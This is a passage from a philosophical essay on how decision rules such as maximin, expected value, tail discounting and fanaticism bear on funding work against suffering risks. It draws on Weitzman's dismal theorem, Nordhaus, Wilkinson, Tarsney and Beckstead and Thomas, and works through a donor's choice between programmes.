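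Knutsson expects critics of s-risk work to say mainly that the money could do more good elsewhere. Someone might also object that people suffering now have a more immediate claim on our empathy. He doesn't think this objection rules out a strong focus on s-risks, but he also wants significant resources to go to present suffering. His argument is therefore better at showing which ways of pursuing a good future are unacceptable than at showing that s-risks should come first.

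Virtue-based arguments, which also don't start from expected value, have a similar gap. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding argues that virtues can still guide people who reject consequentialist views or find no guidance in them. Knutsson also recommends traits such as compassion, caution and contentment, partly because contented people may feel less need to create ever more beings. A compassionate donor would want to relieve suffering, but she would still have to decide between a programme that helps patients in pain today and one that might prevent far more suffering in a future that may never come.

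## What each rule implies when the probability is tiny

The less likely the worst future is, the harder it is to justify a programme that helps only there, but some rules ignore this. In the donor's three-option table, the targeted programme prevents 100,000p units of suffering in expectation, where p is the probability of the worst future. That is only 1 unit if p is one in 100,000, while the broad programme still prevents about 38. As p falls, the rules recommend these programmes:

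| Rule | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in a billion | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin or minimax regret | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted | Broad |
| Easwaran's rule with infinite weight on the worst outcome | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted | Broad |
| Expected value | Targeted | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Maxmin expected utility, with p as the top of her range | Targeted | Broad | Broad | Broad |
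| Risk-weighted expected utility, with R(x) = x² | Targeted | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Lexical view with expected value, if the broad programme prevents 1 unit of extreme suffering in the bad future | Targeted | Targeted | Broad | Broad |

Under the rules in the first two rows, the choice depends on whether the worst future is possible at all. The donor makes the same choice whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, but reverses it at zero. She therefore needs to know when she may treat a future as impossible. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) describes two views. According to the principle of regularity, only something impossible should get a probability of zero, so she could hardly ever rule out a terrible future she can imagine. On a knowledge-based view, she may assign zero to anything she knows will not happen, perhaps because it would break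 a physical law. She could then rule out some futures, but two people with almost the same evidence could make opposite choices because one claims to know that a future will not happen, while the other thinks this is only extremely likely.

A donor who uses expected value doesn't have this problem, because a probability of one in a billion gives her almost the same totals as a probability of zero. She would return to the targeted programme only if the worst future were far worse than the table assumes. Since the programme removes a tenth of the suffering there, the worst future would have to contain more than about 380/p units, where p is its probability. That is about 38 million units if the probability is one in 100,000, and 380 billion if it is one in a billion.

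### Severity that grows as probability falls

Perhaps less likely futures are also worse. Suppose the chance that suffering exceeds a severity s is

s^(−a)

for every s above 1. This is a Pareto tail with index a. We can divide the futures into tenfold steps, from 1 to 10 units, from 10 to 100 and so on. Each step contains ten times as much suffering as the one before but is 10ᵃ times less likely, so it contributes 10^(1 − a) times as much to expected suffering.

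| Index a | Each step compared with the one before | First step | Total up to 10¹⁰ units | Total up to 10²⁰ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.32 times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | the same | 2.3 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 times | 2.3 | 396 | about 40,000 |

With an index of 1.5, the first three steps contain 97% of all expected suffering, so the donor could ignore every future with more than 1,000 units and make only a small error. With an index of 0.8, each step contains more expected suffering than the one before. The step from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ units contains 37% of the total up to 10²⁰ units, although the chance of reaching it is less than one in a thousand trillion. Because rarer and worse futures keep adding more to the total, expected suffering is infinite.

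There is presumably some limit to how much suffering could exist in the part of the universe that people can affect. This limit makes expected suffering finite, but with an index of 0.8, the expected amount depends heavily on how high the limit is. Raising the limit tenfold raises expected suffering by 58%, and nobody knows the limit to within a factor of ten.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known dispute about such tails concerns climate change. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about rare disasters can cause ordinary cost-benefit analysis to fail. This result, now known as the dismal theorem, combines a claim about evidence with a claim about welfare.

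Limited evidence should make a forecast's tails fatter. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, but you have to estimate its spread from a few observations. The true spread may be larger than your estimate, so your forecast should follow a t-distribution, which has a power-law tail and gives extreme values a higher probability than the bell curve does. More observations help, but people have the fewest observations of extreme events.

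The claim about welfare is that losing consumption hurts people more the poorer they are. In the utility functions economists usually use, the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the fat tail makes near-zero consumption too probable, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should sacrifice almost anything today to be sure of slightly more consumption in the future.

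To show that the problem might be real, Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They implied about a 5% chance of warming by more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases from thawing soils, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He described these figures as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

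Weitzman made the total finite by putting a very large but finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on reducing the risk of a single death. He did not recommend spending everything on the climate. The recommended policy then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities.

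### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes weak tail dominance from the strong kind that Weitzman's theorem requires. He imagines officials deciding how close to a fault line people may build. They first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then for rarer and rarer ones. Under weak tail dominance, the rare earthquakes make a big difference, but the safe distance eventually levels off. Under strong tail dominance, it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, so there is no best policy.

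Nordhaus also gives a simple version of the theorem. Let c be consumption, and suppose that near zero its probability density is proportional to cᵏ, so a lower k means a fatter tail. Let α, which is above 1, measure how quickly an extra unit becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Expected utility is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0

In one of Nordhaus's examples, α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, and expected utility is finite. In another, α is 3.5 and k is 1, and expected utility is infinitely negative. The badness of the outcomes has a Pareto tail with index (k + 1)/(α − 1), which is about 1.67 in the first example and exactly 0.8 in the second. (Nordhaus's draft says that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is also finite in the first example, but by his own condition it is infinite, because it is finite only if k + 1 − α is above zero.) A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result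 only if it is fat enough for the way one values losses.

He raises several objections to applying the theorem. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should be willing to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth is one in 10^1,000,000. People don't act like this, and he thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also argues that evidence about past climates puts an upper bound on warming, and that the distribution of falls in consumption during past economic disasters doesn't have a fat enough tail.

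The asteroid objection is convincing. When one outcome is infinitely bad, maximising expected utility leads to much the same choices as maximin, and people who reject those choices under maximin have no reason to accept them here. The evidence from past disasters is weaker, because no economy in the record went through a collapse of civilisation. Weitzman's main point was that we can learn little from such records about events more extreme than any in them.

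Nordhaus's most useful point for the donor is that a policy's benefits may not have the same tail as the outcomes it is meant to improve. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they would make no difference to what society should do, however much they added to the expected loss. Suppose suffering has a Pareto tail with index 0.8, but the targeted programme works only in futures with less than 10¹⁰ units of suffering. The programme's expected benefit is then finite, and worse futures add nothing to the case for it.

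Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations don't meet. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested it by estimating the tail index of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. They also pooled published estimates and could not reject the theorem. Another version of the paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, calls the pooled result "qualified support".

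None of this carries over directly to suffering risks. People cannot consume less than nothing, so the infinity in Weitzman's theorem comes from how badly a loss hurts, not from the size of the loss. Expected suffering, as defined here, counts every unit equally, so it can be infinite only if there is no limit to how much suffering the future could contain.

### When the expected value of the future is undefined

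People who count happiness as well as suffering may have a different problem. Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, even if every possible future has a finite value. He starts with a known puzzle called the Pasadena game. It gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

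1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. Adding the terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks the future may be similar. In his model, humanity spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may found a new one or die out. A disaster in one cluster doesn't affect the others, so civilisation may last extraordinarily long. Value depends on the total number of years the clusters exist, and the average year is equally likely to be good or bad. If clusters reproduce as often as they die, both the good and the bad futures have a Pareto tail with index 0.5. Each tenfold step in value, in either direction, then contributes about 3.2 times as much to the expected value as the one before.

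The result would disappear if clusters died out slightly more often than they reproduced, because very long futures would then be much rarer. But Wilkinson needs only a non-zero probability that his model is correct, because the whole calculation has no defined total if even a small part of it has none. We then can't use expected value theory to judge whether saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, even if the distant future is the same either way.

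He considers four remedies:

- **Sensitivity to risk.** One can make extra value count for less as the amounts grow, for example by replacing each amount with its fourth root.
- **Relative expectation theory.** One can compare two options at the same point in their distributions, median with median and so on, and average the differences. This shows that saving the child is better, but gives no answer about reducing the risk of extinction.
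- **Principal value theory.** One can cut off all values beyond some distance from zero, then move the cut-off further and further out. For futures like these, the result depends on where one puts zero, so the theory doesn't apply.
- **Invariant value theory.** This is Wilkinson's own proposal. One cuts off an equal slice of probability at the best and worst ends, then makes the slices smaller and smaller. It can rank options in all his test cases.

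The first remedy would weaken the case for work on s-risks, because it requires people to be risk-seeking about terrible outcomes. If badness is the fourth root of the amount of suffering, 10,000 units for certain are as bad as a coin toss between 160,000 units and none, though the coin toss has eight times the expected suffering. The donor would fund the targeted programme only if p were above about 0.19, compared with 0.00038 under ordinary expected value.

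Under invariant value theory, by contrast, if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones in Wilkinson's model, any reduction in the risk of extinction is infinitely better than any benefit to people today. If bad futures are slightly more likely, the same is true of any increase in that risk. In both cases, making miserable civilisations slightly less likely and happy ones more likely is better than any present benefit, which would fit the priorities of people who work on s-risks.

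Wilkinson accepts these results as what a risk-neutral theory must imply, but they are also a reason to doubt that such a theory is a good guide. Under it, if someone's estimate of the chance that the future is good moved from 49.9% to 50.1%, human survival would change from infinitely bad to infinitely good.

A donor who counts only suffering would face infinite expected suffering under every option, rather than an undefined total, so she too would have to compare the differences between options.

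### Fanaticism and tail dominance

Fanaticism is the thesis that even a tiny probability of a vast enough outcome can outweigh a certain modest one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates it with a choice between two charities. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria with your $2,000. The other funds research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Under expected value, you should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's definition doesn't require infinite value, because for any probability above zero, some finite number of blissful lives would be enough.

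*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also defines a negative version of fanaticism. Someone who accepts it would choose a very bad outcome for certain over a gamble that would almost certainly turn out very well, if the gamble carried a tiny risk of something bad enough.

Tail dominance is a different claim, about how suffering is distributed over possible futures, and it can hold even when the worst ones are fairly likely. If p is 3% in the donor's table, the worst future accounts for over 99% of expected suffering. Preparing for something with a 3% chance is no more fanatical than insuring a house against fire. The donor could ignore every probability below one in a million and still fund the targeted programme. Someone can also accept fanaticism but think the worst futures contribute little to expected suffering, because their probability falls faster than their severity grows.

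The same distinction helps with Pascal's mugging, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2009. In a version about harm, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says he will otherwise use secret powers to cause enormous suffering. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If your doubts make you reluctant to pay, he can threaten to cause even more suffering.

Whether this works depends on how quickly your doubts grow with his claims. Suppose the chance that he could carry out a threat of s units is s^(−1.5). A threat of 10,000 units then amounts to 0.01 units of expected suffering, and a threat of a million to only 0.001, so a larger threat gives you less reason to pay. If the chance is s^(−0.8), the same threats amount to 6.3 and 15.8 units, and he can get your wallet by making a large enough threat. A leverage penalty of the kind Baumann describes would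 protect you, but it rests on a belief about the world, so under fanaticism you should still pay if your evidence happened to support the stranger.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you die that night, having had less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years.

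"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory about risky choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a sufficiently large one, which is almost the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a better outcome, however much better it is. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

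The same problem arises for harms. Given a choice between a certain year of agony and a 99.9% chance of ten years, most people would choose the single year, because the alternative is ten times as much agony and almost as likely. For the same reason, a 99.9% chance of ten years seems better than a slightly smaller chance of a hundred. Repeating this step 50,000 times leads to a less than one in 10²¹ chance of 10^50,000 years of agony. If "better than" is transitive, the certain year is better than this tiny risk, and we should accept the year to avoid it.

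We can avoid that conclusion and keep transitivity only if we are timid about harm. At some point, we must then accept ten times as much agony, or any larger amount, to make the agony very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, since the usual ways of justifying it involve seeking risk when the outcomes are terrible. They criticise both timid and reckless theories and don't settle on either.

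### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is much more plausible than the consequences of denying it. He accepts that fanaticism seems absurd but doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. People who can't feel the difference between those probabilities are unlikely to have reliable intuitions about one in 10¹⁰⁰.

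Southan explains in a summary of the paper that people who deny fanaticism also have to either reason differently about high and low stakes or be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in probability. For example, you might prefer a 1% chance of saving 200 people to saving one person for certain, but refuse the same gamble when both numbers of people are a billion times larger. It is hard to see why the size of the numbers should matter if the proportions stay the same.

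Putting an upper limit on the badness of suffering also makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Suppose s units of suffering have a badness of s/(s + 1,000,000). If there is no other suffering, a local catastrophe with a million units adds 0.5. If a distant galaxy already contains 999 million units, the same catastrophe adds only about 0.000001. It then matters about 500,000 times less, though the victims suffer just as much. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about events in ancient Egypt and defends it against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. This is the strongest of his arguments, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about small probabilities.

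Tarsney's argument supports only part of this case. He points out that real choices rarely raise the probability of success from zero to a tiny number. A voter's candidate, for example, might already have a 50% chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism in practice therefore has to say that some sure improvement outweighs any sufficiently small change in probability, whatever the stakes.

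Tarsney shows that this can lead a donor to accept a series of trades that is certain to increase suffering. Imagine a draw with 1,000 tickets, one of which will decide how much suffering there is. Each ticket starts at 5,000 units. The donor can take 1 unit off every ticket if she adds 1,001 units to one of them. If she thinks the sure improvement outweighs any one-in-a-thousand danger, she accepts, and then accepts the same trade for each of the other tickets. After 1,000 trades, every ticket has lost 1,000 units and gained 1,001, leaving 5,001 units whichever ticket is drawn.

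She could avoid most such cycles in practice by ignoring only much smaller changes. With a threshold of one in 10¹⁵, she would need a thousand trillion trades to complete a cycle. Tarsney thinks this makes the problem less serious but doesn't remove it.

His argument assumes that a better or worse outcome is always possible. He notes that someone who cares only about suffering might deny that outcomes can always be better, since she could regard a world with no suffering as perfect. But the version about harms requires only that outcomes can always be worse, and her view gives her no grounds to deny that.

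Tarsney does not conclude that people should be fanatical. He favours a view that lets someone have no preference between a sure improvement and a small change in the odds of something vast. On this view, the donor may accept the trades for a while, as long as she stops before they leave her worse off for certain. This is a reasonable compromise, but it does little to help her decide which programme to fund.

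### The case against, and two ways out

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it would require strange choices. Tarsney describes a choice between a guaranteed century of excellent life and a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better, with instant death otherwise. He expects most people to choose the century, no matter how good the prize is.

Beckstead and Thomas add objections that don't rely on intuitions about particular gambles. One involves a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of suffering, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Its expected suffering is infinite, so someone who minimises expected suffering would accept any finite amount of suffering to avoid it. Yet every possible result is finite, and so less bad than she judged the lottery to be. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has a problem like this or violates the even more basic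 principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

They also show that reckless people must become obsessed with infinite outcomes. Someone who would accept any finite suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a vast but finite amount should be at least as willing to accept it to avoid the same chance of endless suffering, and only proof that endless suffering is impossible could change her mind.

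One response is to limit how bad an outcome can be. This makes distant suffering relevant, and it can also lead to reckless choices about harm. In a reversed version of one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, 10¹⁰ years of misery are already very close to the limit. Someone might then prefer a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ years of misery and an hour and one second of joy to a coin toss between 10¹⁰ years of misery and an hour of joy. Few people worried about s-risks could accept risking 10⁷⁰ times as much misery for one extra second of joy.

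The other response is to ignore very small probabilities. According to Tarsney, the philosopher Bradley Monton defends this view largely because it avoids fanaticism. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the donor's table, ignoring futures with a probability below one in 10,000 would make no difference, since under expected value she already funds the broad programme at that probability. It would matter only if the worst future became much more severe as it became less likely.

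The main difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities is deciding where to draw the line. The simplest version also depends on how the possibilities are divided up, because any likely outcome consists of many unlikely ones. A more careful version, called tail discounting, ignores a fixed share of probability at the best and worst ends of each option's range of outcomes. But even under this version, a tiny difference in probability near the line can matter enormously, so that a danger to 10⁸⁰ beings just below it would count for less than a danger to one being just above it. Many small dangers can also add up to a large one, which matters if there are many separate routes to an s-risk.

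Tail discounting may not change much in practice either. Tarsney points out that reducing the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly below 50% is as important with discounting as without it, because neither figure is small. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting protects people from Pascal's mugging but argues that the far future can still matter most. So ignoring small probabilities would not necessarily rule out work on s-risks.

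Ignoring probabilities below some threshold could rule out particular arguments. Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction relies on a miserable future with a one-in-10-million chance, which someone with a threshold of one in a million would ignore.

### Whether maximin escapes the objection

Maximin avoids infinite and undefined totals because it doesn't add anything up, but it has an even more extreme version of the problem with fanaticism. A fanatic needs a vast difference in severity to make up for a tiny probability, while a follower of maximin needs only a slight one. She would choose a million units of suffering for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1,000,001 units and no suffering otherwise. A fanatic who uses expected value would choose the gamble, because its expected suffering is only about a millionth of a unit.

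Pascal's mugger would also find her easier to exploit. He needs to name only one threat that is worse than every other future she considers possible and that paying would rule out, rather than larger and larger threats until they outweigh her doubts. Like someone obsessed with infinite outcomes, she could refuse only if she were certain he was lying.

Yet maximin in its classic form places no value on making the worst future less likely if it remains possible, so it is not fanatical about the small changes in probability that Tarsney discusses. A follower of maximin therefore gives up too much to remove a remote possibility and too little to make a likely disaster rare. Leximin and Easwaran's rule do value making the worst future less likely, but anyone who follows them still gives up too much to remove a remote possibility.

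Requiring a threat to be realistic, as Gardiner does, would protect her from the mugger. But if "realistic" means "above some probability", this is another way of ignoring small probabilities and has the same difficulties. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the chance of a cruel dictatorship is five in a million. The dictatorship counts as a realistic threat if she lists it as one future, but not if she divides it into ten equally likely versions, because each version falls below the threshold.

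Her best defence is still that she uses maximin only under deep uncertainty, when she doesn't know that the worst future is extremely unlikely. But then her reason for prioritising that future depends on her not knowing this. If good evidence later showed that its probability was at most one in a billion, she would have to give up maximin for that decision. If she then used expected value, she would fund the broad programme.
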